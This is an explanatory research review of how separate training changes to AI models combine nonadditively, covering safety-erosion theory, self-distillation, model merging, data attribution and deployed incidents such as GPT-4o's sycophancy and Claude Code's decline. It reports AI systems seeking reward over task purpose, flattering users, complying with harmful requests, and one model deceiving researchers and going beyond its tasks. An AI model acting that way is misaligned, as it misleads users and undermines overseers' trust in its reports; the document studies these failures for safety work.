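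Testing updates separately can therefore underestimate their combined harm. Suppose the harm follows the fourth-power law exactly, and a developer splits a fine-tuning run into two halves with the same kind of data. If each half alone does harm δ to the original model, the whole run does 2⁴δ = 16δ. Adding the separate effects predicts 2δ, so the interaction is 14δ. The second half does 15 times as much harm after the first half as it would do alone. In this theory, training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so doubling the learning rate also multiplies the harm by 16.

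These figures apply to harm as Springer and colleagues measure it, by how much less probable the ideal answers become. A refusal rate could follow a different curve. The law also covers only early training, and its basic version assumes that the original model behaves ideally on the safety tasks, though the researchers write that weaker conditions are enough. Most importantly, the law requires the path to bend toward the sensitive directions, and how much it bends depends on both the task and the starting model.

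Guo and colleagues' measurements partly support this picture. They estimated how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the parameters, and found that a few directions of change account for much of this sensitivity. However, safety training had reduced the sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased it 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Springer and colleagues' formula uses the sensitivity of the original model. If sensitivity rises during fine-tuning, a measurement taken beforehand could overstate the model's robustness.

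### Repeating the same recipe

When a developer applies an update repeatedly, earlier training can affect the result each time. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a method in which a model learns from itself. The teacher is the model with an extra cue in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the cue. The student learns to match the teacher, then becomes the teacher for the next round.

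Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only 20 training prompts, all harmful requests that the original models refused or answered safely. The cue was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. With "Excellent" as the cue, training on text written by the teacher raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. Training on text written by the student raised it only to between 47% and 57%. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the point in training where each model scored as most misaligned on validation data, but not by enough to explain a rise to 97%.

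A rate that climbs from round to round could mean that the effects of the rounds add up, or that earlier rounds change the effect of later ones. Separating the two would require training the original model on text from a late round. In either case, the current model writes the training text, so each round is a different update and a test of the first round doesn't cover later ones.

Harmless prompts also caused misalignment when an algorithm selected them, though randomly chosen ones did not. With the selected prompts and training text written by the student, compliance rose to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. The algorithm estimates how far training on each prompt would push the current model toward unsafe answers. It repeats the estimate during training because the ranking of prompts depends on the model's current parameters. A prompt that would do no damage early in training may therefore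 do damage later. The algorithm searches for bad cases using answers from an already misaligned model, so the selected prompts don't represent what a developer would normally encounter.

### The same documents at different checkpoints

A more direct way to test whether earlier training matters is to apply the same kind of update to several checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned each on synthetic documents that described the model's grader as wanting one thing and its users or developers as wanting another.

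Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The effect of the same kind of documents thus depended on how much reinforcement learning came before, which is an interaction between two stages of training. This result differs from Bakman and colleagues' because checkpoints from different points in a run may behave differently even before the update, so ordinary tests might have revealed a difference in advance.

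*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on another model, Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, since the models and their training differ, but a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning always changes the effect of later fine-tuning in this way.

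Earlier training can also fail to change what a later stage does, even when researchers design it for that purpose. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether training on documents can protect a model from the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause. The researchers generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their training tasks. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text, but this did not prevent the misalignment. The idea resembles the inoculation prompts in Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, except that the model learned it in an earlier stage of training instead of receiving it as an instruction.

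### Adding environments to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks with a method of scoring the model's attempts. Developers may train on many environments at once, and the effect of adding one can depend on which others are included.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The paper predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about how its attempt will be scored and aims for a high score regardless of the task's purpose.

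A simpler model in an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Physics of RL*, helps explain the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model seeks reward, r the average score of those attempts, and s the average score of the others. The expected score is

pr + (1 − p)s

Training makes reward-seeking more common when r is greater than s. The model also learns local skills, which raise s in one environment but may be useless in others. The outcome depends on whether r or s increases faster.

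Variety affects this race through transfer. Suppose there are N environments with equal shares of a fixed amount of training, and a fraction c of what the model learns in one environment carries over to each of the others. The effective amount of practice for any one environment is then

1/N + c(1 − 1/N)

of the total. If reward-seeking carries over completely (c = 1), this is 1 for any number of environments. If a local skill doesn't carry over at all (c = 0), it is 1/N. With one environment, both get the full amount of practice. With 100 environments, reward-seeking still gets all of it and each local skill gets 1%.

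*Physics of RL* also lets training continue until the model stops changing, in which case the same advantage produces a threshold. If reward-seeking starts out with better scores and transfers well while local skills barely transfer, it takes over once the number of environments reaches a critical value. If that value is 50, training on any one environment, or even any 49, doesn't produce a reward-seeking model, but training on all 50 does. A leave-one-out test would then attribute the reward-seeking to whichever environment the developer removed, although none of them is special.

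Both the number and the content of the other environments matter. Local skills are more likely to transfer between similar environments, so adding a near-copy of an existing environment favors reward-seeking less than adding an unfamiliar one. The same environment could therefore seem harmless when a developer adds it to a narrow set but lead the model to learn reward-seeking when added to a broad one.

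The starting model matters too. The pressure toward reward-seeking is proportional to

p(1 − p)(r − s)

which is the slope of the expected score with respect to the log-odds of p. If one model seeks reward in 0.1% of attempts and another in 1%, the pressure is about ten times as strong in the second. In a test of 100 attempts, the developer would expect to see reward-seeking 0.1 times in one model and once in the other, and could easily conclude that neither does it. Unlike the two small networks with identical outputs, these models do behave differently, but the difference is too rare for the test to find. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a "rich-get-richer" pattern and uses it to explain why a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning matter so much.

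These predictions are more trustworthy if reward-seeking scores better and transfers better than the alternatives. *Physics of RL* assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that transfer between environments is additive, and that local skills don't help a reward-seeking model, and it describes all three assumptions as unrealistic. Readers also objected in the comments that drives specific to one context might make effective strategies easier to learn, and that skills such as arithmetic transfer widely without being reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favor useful general skills at least as much as reward-seeking.

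The author suggests testing the model on small language models, where researchers can measure transfer and starting tendencies directly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied training history by training agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environments drove how the agents generalized. The combined effect of two environments might therefore depend on whether the same feature stands out in both, which a count of environments would not capture.

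## Have combined changes altered deployed AI products?

At least two AI companies have blamed a combination of changes for a problem in a deployed product. OpenAI did so after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and Anthropic did so a year later when its programming tool, Claude Code, got worse. Neither company published the measurements needed to tell whether the changes interacted, their separate effects added up, or a single change was responsible. There is better evidence of interactions involving software faults, where another change hid a fault from testers or suddenly made it much worse.

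### The flattering update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI prepared the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the answers of a version nicknamed HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

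HH did less well in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", where experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Some felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, so the warning may have been clearer than OpenAI described. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B tests liked it.

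The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Interaction, accumulation or one bad change?

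On April 29, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to a single cause, the company's excessive focus on short-term user feedback. On May 2, OpenAI described a combination of changes in the update, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy.

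One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

To show an interaction among the three named changes, OpenAI would need sycophancy rates for up to eight models, one for each combination of changes, and it has published none of these. The separate tests of each change can't substitute for them. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so its description of the changes as "beneficial" must refer to other measures.

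The explanation from April 29 therefore remains possible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to one cause: training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, similarly thinks the signal based on user ratings was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever reward is easiest to raise. If that is right, adding this one signal to the previous pipeline would have caused most of the problem.

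Evidence also suggests that sycophancy accumulated across updates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post quoted by Fortune. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored, a March release nicknamed GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Because GG was already more sycophantic than earlier versions, comparing HH with GG would understate how much more sycophantic ChatGPT had become since the start of the year.

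An interaction is still plausible. If one reward signal was limiting sycophancy, each change might have been tolerable alone, but together they might have outweighed it. Alternatively, each change might have weakened the signal a little and raised sycophancy a little, so that the effects simply accumulated. OpenAI also writes that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. That could be an interaction with what ChatGPT has stored about a particular user, and need not involve any other change to training. Lambert notes that OpenAI also updated the system prompt, which is another possible cause.

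The way OpenAI chose HH may also have contributed. If people prefer models that flatter them, choosing the most popular of several candidates tends to favor a flattering one, whether or not any changes interact. The most likely explanation seems to be that OpenAI gave too much weight to user approval in a model that was already too agreeable. The published evidence supports this explanation better than it supports an interaction, though it can't rule one out.

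### The combined model passed its tests

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, so testing the changes separately can't fully explain the failure. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The A/B tests were a particularly weak check on sycophancy. They recorded ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. The new reward signal had trained the model to win the same kind of approval, so a flattering model could be expected to do well in these tests.

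After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early and explain the known limitations of small updates. These measures improve the assessment of the finished model. They don't show which change caused a problem or whether changes interacted, but a company can stop a release without knowing that.

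In May 2025, OpenAI was still using its deception evaluations mainly to track progress. In September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

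### A brevity instruction in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent that writes and edits software. In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code's answers had become worse, and in April it published the results in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company traced the complaints to three changes to prompts, settings or product code, none of which involved training.

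| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked from the outside like one broad and inconsistent decline. Going by the dates, only the first two could have affected the same session, and only for 12 days. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent, and had accepted this in exchange for faster answers. Most of the decline was therefore a series of separate problems, and Anthropic attributes only the third to a combination of changes.

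Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that allowed at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps where the model runs a command or edits a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of internal tests and released the line with the new model on April 16. During the investigation, it removed individual lines from the prompt and tested the results on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the brevity line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

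Anthropic writes that the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". But the 3% comes from removing the line from the finished prompt, a leave-one-out test that captures both the line's own effect and any interactions with the rest of the prompt. To separate them, Anthropic would have to add the line to the old prompt and run the same evaluation. It has not published such a result, and elsewhere in the post it attributes an "outsized effect on intelligence" to this one addition.

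The weeks of successful testing don't show that the line was harmless alone, because the testing used a narrower set of evaluations. Those evaluations may have left out the kind of task that suffered, or included too few tasks to detect the drop. If a model solves about half the tasks and the drop is 3 percentage points, each version needs about 2,100 tasks for that drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the two versions' results are independent. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

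Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. A drop of the same size in two models is less likely to be a fluke, and it suggests that the line's effect didn't depend much on the model.

### Faults that other changes hid

The bug in Claude Code's handling of old reasoning gives clearer evidence of an interaction. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that it can later see why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. The bug instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

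Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those where staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

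Anthropic gives no rates, so suppose for illustration that the bug makes Claude forgetful in 30% of resumed sessions and the display change prevents this completely. The rate is then 30% with the bug alone and 0% with neither change, with the display change alone, or with both. The interaction is 0 − 30 − 0 + 0 = −30 percentage points. A tester with the display change would correctly find that the bug has no effect in that setup, but that result would be wrong for a user without the display change. The interaction is well supported, because engineers identified the change that suppressed the bug.

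Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a bug on one type of chip that occasionally made Claude drop the most probable token when choosing what to write next. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected a mismatch in numerical precision, which they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug that the workaround had hidden for months, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

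Even then the bug was hard to study, because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Testing the precision fix alone would not have exposed the bug while the workaround was in place.

The same postmortem gives figures for another fault. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and the misrouted share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. If that change would have misrouted nothing without the error, the interaction is 16 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 15.2 percentage points. This figure covers a single hour, counts misrouted requests rather than bad answers, and is not evidence about training. Still, it is a large interaction in a deployed AI product,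 and an add-one test of the August 29 change on a correctly working system would have missed it.

### Finding the cause

Anthropic could investigate the brevity line much more easily than OpenAI could investigate its update. Removing a line from a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so each test required only another run of the evaluations. OpenAI had changed the training and would have needed a new training run for each combination of changes. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy because no deployment evaluation measured it, while Anthropic's tests of coding ability were too narrow to detect the drop.

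Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines to measure what each contributes. This should catch more problems like the brevity line, but it can miss problems with redundant causes, such as two lines that each push the model to write too little. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. That would help them notice faults hidden by internal experiments, though the display change hid the reasoning bug in the public version too.

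OpenAI had already taken a similar step for Codex, its coding agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, writes that the Codex team found no single large cause for complaints about declining quality and instead blamed a "combination of shifts in behavior over time", along with several smaller faults. For example, when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, and more and more sessions were using them. The team also tested hardware types, software versions, prompt changes and web search, but reported no results on how these interact, so "combination" here seems closer to a sum of separate effects.

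The Codex team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so removing flags is far more practical than testing every combination.

xAI did run ablations after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code update had brought back a set of old instructions. xAI identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. It's easy to imagine these lines reinforcing one another in a thread full of extremist posts, but xAI did not publish what each line did alone or what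 they did together.

No developer appears to have published such a comparison since Anthropic's April 2026 report either. The closest later account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared how its reward signals scored different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This kind of audit can identify a reward signal as a likely cause without a new training run for every combination of changes, and it might have helped with the GPT-4o update.

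Mentions of goblins also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the reward made mentions of creatures more common and some of the resulting answers then became fine-tuning data. That would be an interaction between the reward and the reuse of the model's answers, since reuse alone would have had no unusual habit to spread. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which fits this explanation. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may still have included the reward. Training a model with the reward but without the reused answers would help separate the two effects.

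## Why do changes interact, and when do they not?

Changes interact when one alters the conditions that determine the other's effect. Most reported interactions fit one of four mechanisms, though researchers have rarely confirmed the mechanism directly. Mathematically, the effects of small changes should nearly add up, but this expectation is weaker when changes are large, training is long or unstable, or behavior depends on a threshold.

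### Four mechanisms

Two changes can interact because they fix the same problem. Suppose a problem lowers accuracy by 10 points, and each change removes 80% of whatever remains of it. Either change alone gains 8 points. Adding the other then gains only 1.6, which is 80% of the remaining 2, so together they gain 9.6 points instead of 16. This is probably why 32-bit precision made so little difference to ScaleRL, which already had a more stable loss function.

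One change can also make another workable, as when moving the normalization layers let Geiping and Goldstein use an aggressive learning-rate schedule.

Training data can interact in both of these ways at once. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe an idealized model that answers a question correctly only if its training data contains every fact the answer requires. Suppose datasets 1 and 2 both contain one necessary fact, and datasets 3 and 4 both contain another. If z is 1 for a dataset that the developer includes and 0 otherwise, accuracy on the question is

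(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

Adding any one dataset to an empty training set does not change accuracy, and neither does removing any one from the full set of four. Add-one and leave-one-out tests would therefore both assign every dataset zero value, although the four together raise accuracy from 0 to 100%.

A third mechanism is that one change resolves an ambiguity left by another. For example, a model learned from clean number lists that German went with the name Michael, not with the request for numbers. Clarke and colleagues compare this to a 1972 model of animal conditioning. If two cues always appear together before an outcome, a strong association with one limits what the animal learns about the other. Presenting the stronger cue without the outcome weakens that association and lets the other cue gain strength. They suggest something similar could happen when a developer trains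 one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If the coding specialist had an unwanted trait, the student could learn from the other specialists' outputs to show that trait only when coding.

Finally, several changes can shift the balance between competing objectives. For example, OpenAI believes that the changes in its GPT-4o update together weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

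### A threshold example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model flatters users when its summed reward for doing so is positive. The main reward signal contributes −1.0, and a developer adds three new signals that contribute +0.40, +0.35 and +0.30. Any one of the new signals leaves the sum at −0.60 or lower, and any two leave it at −0.25 or lower. All three together raise it to +0.05, so the model starts to flatter users.

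The behavior is nonadditive even though the rewards add exactly. The flattery rate is 0% with any one or two of the signals and 100% with all three, so the three-way interaction is 100 percentage points.

Real models are less abrupt. If s is the summed reward, a softer version of the threshold gives a flattery rate of 1/(1 + e^(−s/0.1)):

| New signals | Summed reward | Rate with a hard threshold | Rate with a soft threshold |
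|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 0% | 0.005% |
| +0.40 | −0.60 | 0% | 0.25% |
| +0.35 | −0.65 | 0% | 0.15% |
| +0.30 | −0.70 | 0% | 0.09% |
| +0.40 and +0.35 | −0.25 | 0% | 7.6% |
| +0.40 and +0.30 | −0.30 | 0% | 4.7% |
| +0.35 and +0.30 | −0.35 | 0% | 2.9% |
| All three | +0.05 | 100% | 62% |

With the soft threshold, adding the three signals' separate effects gives a predicted flattery rate of about 0.5%, but the actual rate is 62%. Testing the signals in pairs would at least give a warning. The signals do not interact on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds of flattery are ten times the summed reward. A developer who could measure the reward for flattery directly would see how much of the margin each signal uses up and could add these amounts to predict the total. Long reinforcement learning may also make the threshold sharper, since training keeps pushing the model in whichever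 direction the summed reward favors.

### Why small changes nearly add up

Let x and y be the sizes of two changes, where 0 means absent and 1 means full size. If the measurement f varies smoothly, a second-order expansion around the baseline gives

f(x, y) ≈ f(0, 0) + ax + by + cx² + dy² + kxy

When we put this into the interaction formula, every term except kxy cancels. If c and d are zero, halving both changes halves their separate effects and quarters the interaction. Suppose a and b are 4 points and k is 2. At full size, the separate effects are 4 points each and the interaction is 2, which is 20% of the 10-point joint effect. At half size, the separate effects are 2 points each and the interaction is 0.5, which is 11% of the 4.5-point joint effect.

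Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, work out what k depends on when the changes are additions or removals of training examples. If two changes move the model's parameters by δ_A and δ_B, the interaction is approximately

δ_Aᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measurement with respect to the parameters. It is zero if H is zero, meaning that the measurement is a linear function of the parameters. It is also zero if the two shifts are at right angles under H, meaning roughly that they affect the measurement through different features of the model. The formula assumes that the parameter shifts themselves add up. That can fail, because one change can alter how the model responds to training on the other.

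For a simple classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complement each other if their labels differ. A pair with different labels helps locate the boundary between the labels, much as the clean number lists did. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also found both patterns among images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

It might seem that a developer could avoid interactions by making many small changes instead of a few large ones. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. Split a large change into n equal parts, and suppose each pair of parts has an interaction of k/n². The total is then

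k(n − 1)/(2n)

which is 0.25k for two parts and 0.475k for twenty. With twenty parts, each pairwise interaction is only k/400, probably too small for any test to detect, but there are 190 of them. If some are positive and others negative, they partly cancel.

### Where the expansion fails

The argument for near-additivity holds only when first-order effects are large compared with second-order ones. If a model is already as good as possible on some behavior, changes have no first-order effect on that behavior, because any small move in either direction makes it worse. Springer and colleagues assume this about safety training, so harm in their theory grows with the square of the distance moved. If two updates each move the model the same distance in the same sensitive direction and each causes harm h alone, together they cause 4h. At half the size, each causes h/4 alone and together they cause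 h. The interaction is half of the joint harm at every size, so shrinking the updates doesn't bring them closer to additive.

Thresholds make the expansion fail in a different way. With the hard threshold, the flattery rate is flat around the baseline, so every derivative there is zero and the expansion predicts that no combination of signals has any effect.

Instability has a similar result, because a small change can decide whether a run diverges. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that many standard training routines are not smooth, so doubling a tiny increase in the weight of one training example may not come close to doubling its effect. When that happens, no additive method can predict the outcome well. They found that training for a few hundred steps first is enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the predictions then don't cover the data used in those steps.

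Over a long training run, the effect of a change can reverse. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow". Once it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" hindered it from learning about "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" confirmed this. In language models, they estimated influence without retraining and found that it changed suddenly at known stages of learning. An effect measured at one point in training can therefore have the opposite sign at another.

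### Adding separately fine-tuned changes

Some of the best evidence for additivity comes from task arithmetic, which combines fine-tuned models without further training. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a model's original parameters from its fine-tuned parameters and called the difference a task vector. They computed task vectors for eight image-classification tasks and added them to the original model in different combinations. Models with two vectors added kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. They scaled each sum by a factor chosen using held-out data, so this is not plain addition.

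*Model Merging* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for task arithmetic to work: each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For example, a vector for reading house numbers has no effect on satellite images. Only one of the changes then affects the model's output on any given input, so the success of task arithmetic on separate tasks is weak evidence about how two changes combine when both affect the same behavior, such as how a model responds to criticism.

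The condition also fits the expansion. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) fine-tuned a linearized model, whose outputs are a linear function of its parameters, and found that the task vectors interfered less. But for one type of image model, fine-tuning the linearized model brought no overall gain because it was worse at the individual tasks.

Recent results for language models are more mixed. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used task arithmetic to combine up to 12 fine-tuned models. For Qwen-8B, the merged model beat the best individual model by 1.14 points when combining four models and by 1.49 when combining 12, but for Llama-8B it never beat the best individual model. Merging methods that stayed close to the original parameters maintained performance, while those that moved far away did badly, which is consistent with the expansion.

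Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found much larger losses. They merged 25 randomly chosen groups of eight fine-tuned models. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group kept the loss within 10% on every task. However, their basic formula averages the eight task vectors, which shrinks each to an eighth of its size, so some of the loss could occur without any interaction.

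Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the interaction itself. They compared the merged model's next-token predictions with an additive prediction, which takes the scores with A alone, adds the scores with B alone and subtracts the original model's scores. Their interaction ratio divides the gap between the two by how far the merged model moved from the original. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters on coding prompts, the ratios were:

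| Combination | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Code and a random direction | about 0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 2.5% |
| Code and safety | 8.5% |
| Code and code, from two training runs | 9.3% |

For small shifts, the underlying measure grows with the square of the distance, so a ratio of 8.5% means that the additive prediction missed by roughly 29% of the distance the model moved.

The interaction also depended on the prompts. The ratio for code and safety was 6.0 points higher than for code and mathematics on coding prompts, but only 0.1 points higher on mathematics prompts. On a public set of coding prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template not used in fine-tuning. According to a companion study, the difference fell because the fine-tuning template made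 the separate changes much stronger, which increased the ratio's denominator. The interaction was still present but small by comparison.

All of this evidence concerns adding parameter changes from separate training runs. Training one model on both datasets produces a different model than merging does, so additivity in merging doesn't guarantee additivity in joint training.

### Predicting outputs from training data

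Linear data attribution is closer to what developers do, because researchers test it by retraining the model on different data. It gives each training example a fixed score and predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its examples' scores. MAGIC calculates these scores exactly by differentiating the model's output through the entire training run. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model. When they removed 20%, the predictions were less accurate, which they attribute to curvature.

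That is impressive evidence of near-additivity, but removing examples at random favors additivity. A random 1% of the data rarely includes every example that teaches a particular thing, so the remaining examples can still teach it. Adding or removing a whole data source is a less favorable test because its examples resemble one another. When Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples and retrained, the correlation for ordinary additive scores ranged from strong to nearly zero across six combinations of dataset and model. Including the pairwise interaction term raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67.

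Selecting training examples by score while ignoring interactions can work worse than selecting them at random. Heo and colleagues also selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the model scored 46.8% after training on a random selection and 19.4% after training on the examples with the highest additive scores. When the selection included the interaction term, the model scored 52.7%. The top-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing them by their individual scores produces a redundant set.

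A high rank correlation is not enough for safety limits, because they depend on the size of an effect. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that additive scores can rank the effects of removing groups well but still be far off about the size of those effects.

Heidari and colleagues trained models on many different subsets of the data to test how much a linear predictor misses. On a reasoning task designed to have strong interactions, the predictor's normalized error was 0.669, compared with 0.071 for a method that can represent interactions among many datasets. In a more ordinary experiment that taught Qwen2-7B facts about sports and music, the linear predictor explained 58% of the variance and a single model with interactions explained 67%. Adding only pairwise terms didn't help there, perhaps because there were too many coefficients to estimate. For a news classifier,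 the linear predictor did nearly as well as the best alternative. These results suggest that interactions are much weaker in ordinary fine-tuning than in tasks built to contain them.

### Warning signs

The most natural reason to suspect that two changes will interact is that they affect the same feature, skill or objective. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) shows mathematically that task vectors are likely to interfere when their tasks rely on shared features, and Heo and colleagues' retraining experiments support the same idea for similar examples. But people may be poor judges of what two changes share. Zhu and colleagues expected two runs on the same task to interact very little, but those runs interacted the most. Code also interacted more strongly with safety than with mathematics, although many people would guess that it has more in common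 with mathematics.

A change's past interactions seem to help somewhat in predicting how much it will interact with other changes. Before training models for summarization and translation, Zhu and colleagues used their earlier results to predict which pairs of changes would interact more. All eight of their main comparisons matched the predictions when averaged over six types of prompt. But the eight results are not independent, because the pairs share models, and the predictions did no better than chance on code and mathematics prompts.

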